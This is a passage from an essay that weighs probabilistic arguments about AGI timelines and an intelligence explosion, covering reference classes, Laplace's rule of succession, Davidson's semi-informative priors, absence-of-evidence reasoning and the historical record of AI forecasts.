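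Yudkowsky replied in *The Weak Inside View* that a reference class works when the same causes produce every case. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, partly reflects how fast human engineers think. He argued that if minds running a million times faster did the engineering, progress ought to speed up, whatever the past trend. He admitted that this kind of reasoning gives a direction but no dates or growth rates. A reader of the post answered that computers already did more of the design work for each new generation of chips, and that this extra help had only kept the doubling time from getting longer.

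Hanson put the probability that the pattern would break at one quarter to one half. But he denied that Yudkowsky could avoid comparisons by reasoning about causes. He argued that any such reasoning leaves out most details, and he preferred economists' ways of simplifying because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky thought Hanson applied this standard unevenly, because Hanson's own model of an economy with machine intelligence also described a world that nobody had observed.

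Hanson's reference class also has very few members. Brian Holtz, commenting on a similar model on LessWrong, objected that two transitions in human history are too few to show that a third will follow. Ege Erdil answered that nobody can assume today's growth rate will continue either. Both points are correct, and together they suggest a prior spread over a wide range of outcomes.

### Choosing a reference class

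Forecasts based on reference classes have been accurate in some settings. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, as they said they usually did. Predicting from past essays worked because the students had written many and the new one was much like the rest.

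Self-improving AI has no such supply of past cases. One LessWrong contributor classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky said he would compare it to the origin of life if he had to compare it to anything. He called such exchanges "reference class tennis", since each player can pick the class that gives the answer he already favours. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never meant his growth figures to end the discussion, and that people should compare how reliable their abstractions had been in earlier use.

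A reference class is better if the same causes are at work in the old cases and the new one, if it has many members, if someone would have chosen it without knowing which answer it gives, and if it would have predicted well in the past. On the last test, neither steady growth nor accelerating growth does well enough to exclude the other. A forecaster who assumed steady growth in 1700 would have missed the industrial revolution, and one who assumed accelerating growth in 1960 might have predicted an infinite population.

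Someone who cannot choose between these reference classes can take a weighted average of the priors they imply. Suppose she gives 50 percent of the weight to the steady growth of the last two centuries, which she thinks implies a 1 percent prior for an intelligence explosion. She gives 30 percent to teams like Engelbart's, which she thinks imply 5 percent, and 20 percent to Hanson's transitions, which she thinks imply 30 percent. Her prior is then 0.5 + 1.5 + 6, or 8 percent. Three quarters of that comes from Hanson's transitions, the class she trusts least. To keep her prior near 1 percent, she would have to be almost certain that the other two classes are irrelevant. Thorstad is probably right that the prior is low, but it is hard to justify one as low as 1 percent.

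Yudkowsky had another reason to distrust the feeling that a claim is extraordinary. He told of a man who thought he had a fifty-fifty chance of winning the lottery because he would either win or not. The man had divided the possibilities badly, and Yudkowsky suspected that people do the same with time. A week seems far too short for an AI to become superhuman, but a two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in that time. On a scale from the shortest physical intervals to the age of the universe, a week is nothing special. Yudkowsky admitted that this version of the argument was naive. It assumes that processor speed determines how fast an AI improves, but an AI that has to wait for experiments or new chips is partly limited to a human timetable.

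### The long conjunction

Another argument for a low prior is that an explosion requires many things to be true at once. Alexander Kruel (2012), in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, listed five premises about fast, and therefore dangerous, self-improvement:

1. It is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default outcome of creating AGI.
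5. People will develop AGI quickly.

Kruel used antimatter to illustrate the gap between premises 2 and 3. Half a gram would release about as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, but he cites an estimate that producing it would take 2 billion years. An intelligence explosion might similarly be possible but impractical.

Kruel defined the probability of an explosion as the probability that all five premises are true. He did not assign probabilities to the premises, but suppose that each has an 80 percent chance of being true and that they are independent. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so an explosion can be unlikely even if each premise is likely.

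These premises are not independent, though. Anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible, so premise 3 implies the first two. If premise 3 has an 80 percent chance, then so do the first three together, and the combined probability rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. The figure of 33 percent is correct only if each 80 percent is the chance of a premise given that all the earlier ones are true. When premises support one another, estimating them separately and multiplying the results usually gives too low an answer.

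Some of the premises are also unnecessary. AGI could take decades to develop and still lead to an explosion. An explosion need not be the default outcome either, since someone could cause one on purpose.

Having more than one route to an explosion raises its probability too. Suppose one route is through better software, another is through better chips, and each has a 33 percent chance of succeeding. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55 percent. If they share three of their five premises, the chance is about 45 percent, because a false shared premise blocks both.

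Yudkowsky argued that a hard takeoff could follow from computers doing the research that improves computers, from small changes in brain design having large effects, or from giving an AI vastly more hardware. Any one of these might be enough, but each depends on premises of its own.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* called the choice a false dichotomy because any claim can be logically written in either form. A forecaster can use Kruel's method against the sceptic by pointing out that every route to an explosion must fail for there to be no explosion. With three independent routes, each 80 percent likely to fail, the chance of no explosion is only 51 percent. Listing premises helps find the step that people disagree about, but the number of premises is weak evidence of how probable the claim is.

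### Weak arguments and failed searches

A bad argument for an intelligence explosion usually does not make the explosion less likely, though a critic who has found several may feel that each one does. Suppose a man says his train will be late because he dreamt it. If one train in five on his line is late, the chance that his will be late is still 20 percent, because he was equally likely to have the dream whether or not the train would be late.

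Thorstad argues that Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences of the singularity hypothesis are both inadequate. If he is right, a reader who relied on them should now be about as confident in the hypothesis as she would have been without them. She should be less confident than that only if she has evidence against the hypothesis, such as Thorstad's separate point that good ideas get harder to find.

A failed search is different, because it can be evidence in itself. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she dropped an earring in the bedroom. If she searches carefully enough to find an earring there nine times out of ten, and finds nothing, the chance that it is there falls to 9 percent. If she only glances in from the doorway, and would spot an earring there one time in ten, the chance falls to 47 percent.

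The same applies to a search for good arguments. Suppose a reader thinks an explosion has a 10 percent chance of happening, then learns that capable people have looked for a strong argument that it will and failed to find one. Suppose also that these people had a 5 percent chance of finding a convincing argument if no explosion is coming. The reader should lower her estimate to about 8 percent if they had a 30 percent chance of finding one when an explosion is coming, and to about 1 percent if they had a 90 percent chance.

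How much a failure to find evidence should count depends on what the searchers could have seen. In 1990, nobody could have measured how much AI sped up AI research, because AI did almost none of it. Failing to find such evidence then was very weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion would eventually happen. The longer AI systems do a large share of the research, the more a continued failure should count against one.

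### Breaking trends and narrowing forecasts

Rapid progress in AI has made it less clear which forecast is the extraordinary one. In an exchange on LessWrong, one contributor suggested that the burden of proof falls mainly on whoever expects a trend to break, as it would have in 1995 on someone who expected Moore's law to end. The other replied that physics does limit Moore's law, because transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms. He also thought that people who had narrowed a broad forecast bore a burden of proof themselves.

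*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) defends the first view. It grants that the trend in AI could break but denies that expecting a break is the conservative position. Yarrow Bouchard replied in May 2026 that growth in AI companies' revenue also fits an investment bubble, or AI that is useful only for narrow tasks. Another commenter on the post objected that nobody can extend a trend indefinitely without a reason to think it will last. The population model illustrates the same point, but the objection gives no reason to expect a break at any particular date.

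Critics of short AGI timelines have sometimes had to back down. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a LessWrong post, argued that trends did not justify expecting AGI before 2030. The trend in question came from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The writer conceded "It looks like I was wrong!" in a note added to the post in 2026.

We can calculate how strong the evidence must be to justify shortening a forecast. In the LessWrong exchange's example, a person gives an 80 percent chance that AGI is more than 15 years away. Five years later, she gives a 50 percent chance that it will arrive within 10 years. Both forecasts use the same cutoff date. She first put at most 20 percent on arrival by then, or odds of 1 to 4, and now her odds are even, so the evidence she saw in those five years must have had a Bayes factor of at least 4. If 5 of the original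 20 percentage points were on the first five years, when AGI did not arrive, only 15 were left for the next ten, and she needs a factor of 80 divided by 15, or about 5.3.

It is fair to ask her what the evidence was, but a factor of 4 is not very large. A wet pavement gave a factor of 6 in favour of rain. The contributor who made the demand had also raised their own estimate of the chance of AGI within five or ten years from less than 2 percent to about 5 percent, which takes a factor of at least 2.6.

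In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi made a similar demand of another LessWrong contributor, Abram, who gave about a 50 percent chance of fast, unbounded self-improvement by 2029. Abram first argued that models would soon pass the best humans, since OpenAI's GPT-1 wrote at roughly the level of an elementary-school pupil in 2018 and the best models had reached the level of graduate students by 2024. Tsvi answered that the models learned mostly from human-written text, which might hold them at a human level.

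Abram agreed that this defeated his argument as he had stated it, but said the trend might continue anyway because AI companies had already changed their training methods twice within a few years. In the second change, in 2024, they began training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which let the models learn from their own successful attempts as well as from human writing. AI systems have since passed the human ceiling in mathematics, where they have settled famous open problems. This supports Abram, but his explanation predicted the fastest progress on problems with checkable answers, and much of AI research does not consist of such problems.

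## What decades without a general intelligence imply

A sceptic may distrust all these comparisons and point to AI's own history instead. Artificial intelligence became a field of research in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College, and general intelligence was one of its central aims from the start. Nobody has achieved it. A careful version of the sceptic's argument has five steps:

1. For seventy years, able people with growing budgets have tried to build AGI.
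2. They have failed in every one of those years.
3. A long run of failures is evidence that a task is hard.
4. If a task is hard, success in any particular year is unlikely.
5. So AGI will probably not arrive soon, and neither will an intelligence explosion that depends on it.

This argument allows that AGI is possible. It also doesn't rely on some AI researchers' failed predictions, since a bad forecaster can still be a good engineer. The first two steps are true and the third is hard to deny. The difficulty is in step 4, because "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million.

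### Laplace's rule

The simplest way to estimate the chance that someone will develop AGI next year is to divide past successes by attempts, which gives zero after 70 years without a success. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (Epoch AI, 2022) points out that this method leaves no room for anyone ever developing AGI. It would also have given every invention a zero chance the day before somebody invented it.

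The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a better method while asking how sure a person could be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knew only that it had risen every day so far. His *rule of succession* gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) probability of success after n failures and no successes.

The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. One way to derive the formula is to pick a random number between 0 and 1 as p, then pick another for each trial and count the trial as a success if its number is below p.

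1. The first n trials all fail only if p is the smallest of n + 1 random numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability of this is 1/(n + 1).
2. By the same reasoning, the probability that the first n + 1 trials all fail is 1/(n + 2).
3. If the first n trials have failed, the probability that the next one fails too is the second figure divided by the first, or (n + 1)/(n + 2).
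4. The probability that it succeeds is whatever remains, which is 1/(n + 2).

With 70 yearly failures since 1956, the chance of AGI next year is 1/72, or about 1.4 percent. The chance of no AGI within ten years is the product of the yearly chances of failure, 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 1 − 71/81, or about 12 percent.

A 12 percent chance is low, but many people would plan for it if the event were important. The rule also limits how much a sceptic can conclude from failures alone. She would need almost 100,000 years of them to bring the yearly chance down to one in 100,000. If she thinks the chance is that small after 70 years, she must have some other reason.

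### Davidson's objection

Davidson thinks Laplace's rule makes the chance of AGI too high. Before any trials have taken place, the rule gives the first one a 50 percent chance of success. In 1956, it would have given a 50 percent chance that someone would build AGI within a year, and a 91 percent chance within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises from 91 to 99 percent, because the rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance however short it is.

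Some readers defend the rule by pointing out that the Dartmouth researchers were very hopeful themselves. But people knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

Too much optimism at the start also distorts later estimates. Davidson imagines someone who sees a building that has stood for a month and, ignoring common knowledge about how long buildings last, guesses that it will stand for about another month. Similarly, a forecaster who applies Laplace's rule to AGI doubts only because of the failures so far, though she had good reason to expect a long project before anyone had failed.

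Davidson keeps the form of Laplace's calculation but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of *virtual successes* sets how firmly the forecaster holds her initial estimate. They are imaginary successes from before the first trial, and the fewer there are, the faster real failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule uses one.
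- The *start date* is when failures begin to count.
- The *definition of a trial* might be a calendar year, a certain amount of research or a certain amount of computing power.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

Davidson's central choice is a first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success. Seventy years without AGI then lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370. The change is small because seventy failures are not very surprising when the inputs imply only a 50 percent chance of AGI within the first 299 years. Similarly, after ten dry days, a traveller who had expected rain every other day would lower her estimate for the next day from 1/2 to 1/12, while someone who had expected rain one day in fifty would move only from 1/50 to 1/60.

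The table shows how much of a forecast comes from the first-trial probability and how much from the record. It assumes one virtual success and counts each year since 1956 as a trial.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI within ten years, as of 1956 | Chance within ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
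| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

A sceptic who cites seventy years of failure and gives AGI a 2.6 percent chance of arriving within ten years would have given it 3.2 percent without that record, so her low estimate comes almost entirely from her prior. The record matters much more for an optimist, whose estimate it lowers from 91 percent to 12 percent.

The record also counts against Laplace's rule. The rule gave a run of 70 failures a probability of 1/71, while a forecaster who started at 1/300 would have given it 81 percent. The Bayes factor in favour of the slower forecast is about 58, so someone who gave the two forecasts equal weight in 1956 should now give Laplace's less than 2 percent.

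A similar calculation applies to the claim that AGI is impossible. Suppose someone initially gives this claim a 20 percent chance of being true and otherwise expects AGI at the rate implied by 1/300. After 70 failures, her credence that AGI is impossible rises only to about 24 percent. If she used Laplace's rule instead, it would rise to 95 percent. Only someone who thought AGI would be easy if it were possible should conclude from the record that it is probably impossible.

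### Where the starting figure comes from

The first-trial probability largely determines the result, so it needs a justification. Davidson draws on several reference classes. He thinks the most relevant is ambitious technology that an established scientific field is openly trying to build. He lists 11 past successes with a median completion time of 75 years, but the list leaves out projects that failed, so he lowers the probability. Depending on the size of that adjustment, this class suggests a probability between 1/3,000 and 1/50. Technologies that transformed work and society are rare enough to suggest a probability below 1/130. Famous mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year, though proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

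Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and accepts any prior from 1/1,000 to 1/100. Anyone who picks a prior today also already knows about the failures of the first seventy years, and can easily count them twice by letting them lower the prior and then updating on them again.

The number of virtual successes matters less, unless it is extreme. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and the first 50 trials fail. With one virtual success, the chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/600, which seems too low, because 50 failures are not surprising when each trial has a 1 in 100 chance. With ten, it falls only to 1/105. Davidson prefers values between a half and one.

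The start date also matters less than one might think, because a year of ancient history contained far less technological progress than a modern one. A sceptic could argue that people have tried to automate their work since 5000 BC, which adds almost 7,000 years of failure. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, everything before 1956 counts as about 140 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, including those years lowers the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 from about 4 percent to about 3 percent.

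### Counting effort instead of years

AGI seems more likely to be developed in a year when thousands of people work on AI than in a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total amount of AI research ever done, measured in researcher-years. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI requires. If it could require a hundred thousand researcher-years or a hundred million, going from 1,000 to 2,000 is about as promising as going from a million to two million.

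He sets the first-trial probability so that an ordinary field of research gets the same forecast as before. Research effort in the United States grew by about 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2014, while the number of AI papers grew by about 11 percent a year over the two decades before his report. AI therefore has more trials each year than an ordinary field.

Suppose that AI research does two and a half ordinary years of work in each calendar year. The past 70 years then contain 175 failed trials, and the next ten will contain 25 more trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the additional failures lower the chance of success per trial from 1/370 to 1/475, but the next ten years contain two and a half times as many trials. The chance of AGI within ten years therefore rises from 2.6 to 5 percent. Under Laplace's rule it would stay at about 12 percent, because the additional failures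 would cancel out the effect of the additional trials.

Computing power has grown even faster. Davidson's third definition of a trial is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. OpenAI's GPT-3 held the record in 2020 and cost about $4.6 million to train. Davidson considered futures in which computation becomes 100 times cheaper by 2036 and the largest training run costs either $100 million or $100 billion. That run would use about 2,000 or 2 million times as much computation as GPT-3, so either future would include many trials in sixteen years.

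This definition also makes a later start date more plausible. If nobody had a realistic chance of building AGI until computers could match the processing power of a brain, most of the failures since 1956 say little about the chance now. Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4 percent when he counted calendar years, 8 percent when he counted research and 15 percent when he counted computing power. (The last figure gives half its weight to a late start.)

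Davidson then combined the three, together with a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible. His final estimate, made in 2021, was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent, and about 20 percent by 2100. He deliberately ignored what AI systems could do, and asked what someone should believe if she had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only once a year how much research and computing power had gone into AI, and that AGI did not yet exist. He also calculated that if there was still no AGI by the end of 2025, her estimate for 2036 should drop from 8 percent to 4.6 percent.

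### The assumption of equal chances

Like Laplace, Davidson assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. This cannot be quite right, because AGI surely had a better chance of appearing in 1970 than in 1957, when researchers had hardly begun. Davidson discusses this problem at length in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report.

His main answer is to split AGI into several parts that researchers must all complete. This makes success in the early years much less likely, because nobody can finish every part at once. If the chance of success within the first hundred years stays the same, more of it must fall in later decades. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 rises from 4.2 percent with one part to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred.

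A sceptic who claims to know that several parts are still missing can use the same model to argue for a lower probability. Suppose three independent breakthroughs remained in 2020 and each had a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2036, as Laplace's rule implies after 64 failures. The chance of getting all three would be 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. This result depends heavily on the breakthroughs being independent. If AGI had needed 1,000 breakthroughs and researchers had already made 997, the model would treat the last three as no easier than if researchers had made none. In practice, progress on one part of AI has often helped with others, so a sceptic who wants the lower figure has to say which parts are missing and why they are unrelated.

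Another academic reviewer objected to reducing all this to a single probability. A forecaster may give a 50 percent chance of heads both to a coin she knows is fair and to a coin she knows nothing about, but she knows much more in the first case. The reviewer also noted that the chance of success could change for reasons outside the model, such as a government turning against AI research. Davidson's range of 1 to 18 percent reflects some of this uncertainty and is probably more informative than the central estimate of 8 percent.

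### What "not yet" leaves out

Imagine a man filling a bath in the dark. Once a minute he feels the floor to check whether the bath has overflowed. After ten dry minutes, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that it will overflow in the next minute. He could make a far better prediction if he turned on the light and looked at the water. Depending on the level, he might conclude that the bath will not overflow for a quarter of an hour or that he should turn off the tap at once.

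The fact that no one has built AGI in seventy years doesn't show how close anyone has come. The benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives some idea of the progress so far. It tests AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent.

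There was no AGI in either year. If we count calendar years and start from a yearly chance of 1/300, the absence of AGI in 2026 lowers that chance from 1/369 to 1/370. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent does not affect the calculation.

However, the index does not measure the distance to AGI. An agent that fails more than half of its freelance projects falls short of AGI, which would match humans at virtually any cognitive task, and the remaining projects may be the hardest ones. Scores also vary widely between systems, with two other leading models at about 21 percent in Anthropic's own table. A gain of almost 39 points in thirteen months does not guarantee a similar gain in the next thirteen.

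Still, a jump like this is more probable if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. If it is five times as probable, someone who started from Davidson's 4.6 percent should move to about 19 percent. The factor of five is only an illustration, and a sceptic might choose two, which gives about 9 percent. But she has to choose some factor, and quoting the forecast from failures alone amounts to choosing 1.

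Considering how capable current AI systems are can also lower a forecast. In 2021, Davidson thought his method gave too high a chance of AGI in the following few years, because the best systems were still so far from it. His objection to relying on the record applied to hopeful forecasters as well as sceptics.

### When absence counts as evidence

That nobody has built AGI and that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion are separate facts, and the second is weaker evidence than it sounds. People have tried to build AGI since 1956. But an explosion requires AI systems that can do a large part of AI research, and for nearly all of that time no such systems existed. (They need not be AGI. A system could be very good at AI research and useless at running a school, so a low forecast for AGI does not strictly cap the chance of an explosion.)

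Logic textbooks warn against the *argument from ignorance*, which concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, reply that such arguments can be good, and that the textbook examples are just weak ones. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare two examples. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a hopeless argument, but "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects" may be quite strong if researchers have run tests that would have revealed toxicity.

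As with the search for the lost earring, the weight of silence as evidence depends on how probable it would be under each hypothesis. Hahn and colleagues imagine the organiser of a staff picnic saying that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no evidence either way if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everybody has, Smith is almost certainly coming.

People seem to reason this way without training. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate, from 0 to 10, how convincing arguments should be. Arguments for a positive conclusion averaged 4.53, slightly more than the 4.27 for arguments for a negative one. The reliability of the source mattered much more, with arguments from good sources averaging 5.58 and those from poor sources 3.21.

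*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives two conditions for absence of evidence to be evidence of absence. Someone must have looked, and the evidence must have been more likely to turn up if the hypothesis was true than if it was false. A lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited, but not if a friend in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) applies the same test to Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot that orbits the sun and is too small to see from Earth. Nobody would have seen the teapot whether or not it was there, so not seeing it has a Bayes factor of 1.

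Good's own forecast had a deadline and failed. Believers who set no deadline can still differ in what they should have expected to see by 2025:

- Someone might think that a small program could rewrite itself into a superintelligence on a 1990s desktop computer. If that were true, there might be a 60 percent chance that somebody would have managed it by 2025. The absence of an explosion then has a Bayes factor of 0.4, which lowers a credence of 20 percent to 9.
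- Someone else might expect an explosion only after AI does most AI research. On that view there might have been a 2 percent chance of one by 2025. The Bayes factor is 0.98, and a credence of 20 percent falls to 19.7.

The last view most needs an answer today, and the long record provides little evidence about it. In March 2026, AI was still completing only 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with high-level supervision alone, according to figures reported by Chan and colleagues. In Davidson's terms, the start date for an intelligence explosion is some time in the mid-2020s rather than 1956 or 1965, so there have been very few trials.

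A believer in an intelligence explosion could abuse this reasoning by moving the start date whenever the explosion fails to appear. To prevent that, she should say in advance what share of AI research must be automated before she expects progress to speed up, and how soon after that the speedup should come.

### Sixty years without empirical validation

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes the most direct recent appeal to the record. It criticises two 2025 publications that predicted catastrophe from superintelligence and traces their reasoning back to Good. El Louadi counts "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described in the sixty years since Good's article. He acknowledges the objection that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but answers that sixty years without an instance should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe.

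He is right that absence can be evidence, but the sixty-year wait does little to support him, because for most of those years nobody could have observed what Good described, even if Good was right.

El Louadi's better evidence comes from recent attempts. He writes that every experiment designed to test self-improvement brought modest gains over one or two rounds and then levelled off. This meets Stephens's conditions, since people looked and might have found something. But his main example is OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, whose performance, he says, stopped improving after a few additional steps of reasoning. A model that thinks for longer about one problem is not building a better model, so its levelling off is little evidence of whether a better model could build an even better one.

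He also points out that human researchers, not the models, came up with every major change in how AI systems worked between 2023 and 2025. If he is right, this is good evidence that the loop had not closed by then. It is much weaker evidence that the loop will never close, because people who expect an explosion later also expected humans to still be leading the research in 2025.

El Louadi then offers two measurements. One is a graph of AI progress from 2012 to 2025 that shows no sudden acceleration. He explains that its main line is not a plot of test results. He calculated it from the growth in computing power, using a known formula for how much a given increase in computing power improves a model. The formula gives a smooth line for smooth growth in computing power, so the graph would have looked the same even if models had begun to improve faster than the formula predicts. It is the cabin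 with the friend who covers up the tracks. (Measured progress of this kind did speed up in 2026, as METR reported that November in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.)

The other measurement compares spending on AI research and development, which rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, with yearly gains on a test called MMLU, which fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with a top score of 100 percent, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit, and the decline is not by itself a sign of diminishing returns. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5 percent in October 2025, which left room for a much larger gain, and scores have since risen by a much larger amount.

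El Louadi concludes that the record refutes the core mechanism of an intelligence explosion, but a rough calculation shows that it is only weak evidence against one. Suppose experiments had a 20 percent chance of showing sustained self-improvement by late 2025 if an explosion is coming within ten years, and a 2 percent chance if it is not. The absence of such a result then has a Bayes factor of 80/98, or about 0.82, which would lower a 20 percent probability of an explosion within ten years to about 17 percent. To justify a much larger drop, El Louadi would have to show that an explosion in the 2030s would very probably have left visible signs by 2025.

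## What the record of AI forecasts shows

Sceptics can also appeal to the forecasters' record. People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and every prediction whose date has passed has failed. A bad record like this can be evidence that forecasters are unreliable, and also evidence about what they were forecasting.

Suppose a woman's neighbour tells her every autumn that the coming winter will be hard. Two of the last ten winters were hard, which is normal for her town. She used to trust his warnings and put the chance of a hard winter at 60 percent. But he gives the same warning every year, so it has a Bayes factor of 1, and she should go back to the local average of 20 percent. She has no reason to go lower, because his warnings would be evidence of a mild winter only if he gave them more often before mild winters than before hard ones.

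The ten winters are also evidence about the climate. If she had thought that every second winter was hard, she should revise that belief, but she could have done so from the temperatures alone, without any predictions. Similarly, the absence of AGI in 1980 or 2000 is evidence about how hard AGI is to build, and a method like Laplace's rule already takes it into account. Someone who has lowered her estimate because of seventy years without AGI would count those years twice if she lowered it again because people had predicted success in some of them. But the failed predictions do give her a reason to put less weight on similar predictions today.

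### The early optimists

Muehlhauser (2016), who had earlier run the Singularity Institute, went back to the original sources of many AI predictions in a review for Open Philanthropy. Some of AI's founders were as optimistic as their reputation suggests. In a 1957 talk published with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He also expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

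In 1959 I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5 (1972 to 1989). He thought an "explosion" would follow once such a machine could design a better one. In 1962 he predicted both for 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how much there was. For example, critics often quote Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. In an even more famous quotation, from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in three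 to eight years. Minsky denied ever saying it, and the article makes at least one basic mistake, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what the field believed. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. The first two groups were wrong, but the largest group could still be right.

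The record contains one clear period of excessive optimism about general intelligence, although the popular story is of repeated waves of broken promises. That period ended in about 1973, and few experts afterward discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn each other about raised expectations.

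According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the founders of AI thought that anyone who understood the essence of great chess playing would have found the core of human intelligence. But the methods computers eventually used to master chess were of little use for anything else. A forecaster today who treats success on some difficult test as a sign that AGI is close may be making the same mistake.

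### Ninety-five predictions

The most cited study of forecasters' record is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They worked from 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. He and Sotala then compared the 62 predictions by experts with the 33 by journalists, writers and other amateurs.

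The experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years or more. About a third of them (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of their prediction, and so did 13 of the 33 amateurs. Graphs of how far ahead the two groups had looked were almost identical, and the graph for the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

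They were not surprised that expertise helped so little. Experts tend to do well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AGI may never find out. They concluded that people should be much less certain about any date for AI.

That conclusion seems right, but the comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date less than 22 years ahead, so the failures would include few distant dates. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also points out that comparing failed predictions with all predictions is not the same as comparing old predictions with recent ones. In AI Impacts' corrected version of the data, *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the six predictions from before 1980 probably did put AI fewer years away than later predictions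 did.

The collection is also biased towards people who make public statements about AI. AI Impacts, a group that studies expert opinion on AI, found that such people name earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. Muehlhauser adds that about 70 percent of one set of 65 forecasts came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews by Alexander Kruel. A sceptic who cites the failures of "AI experts" may therefore be citing mostly the people who were most eager to share their views. Some of the predictions also have not failed yet. An expert who said "16 to 25 years" in 2010 meant 2026 to 2035.

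### Forecasts that were too slow

The record also includes claims by sceptics. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translating between languages takes intuition, which he thought computers could not have. Computers now translate between most major languages. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a more serious critic, mocked the grand claims for chess programs in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and noted that no program could play even at an amateur level. In 1967 he lost a game to MIT's chess program Mac Hack.

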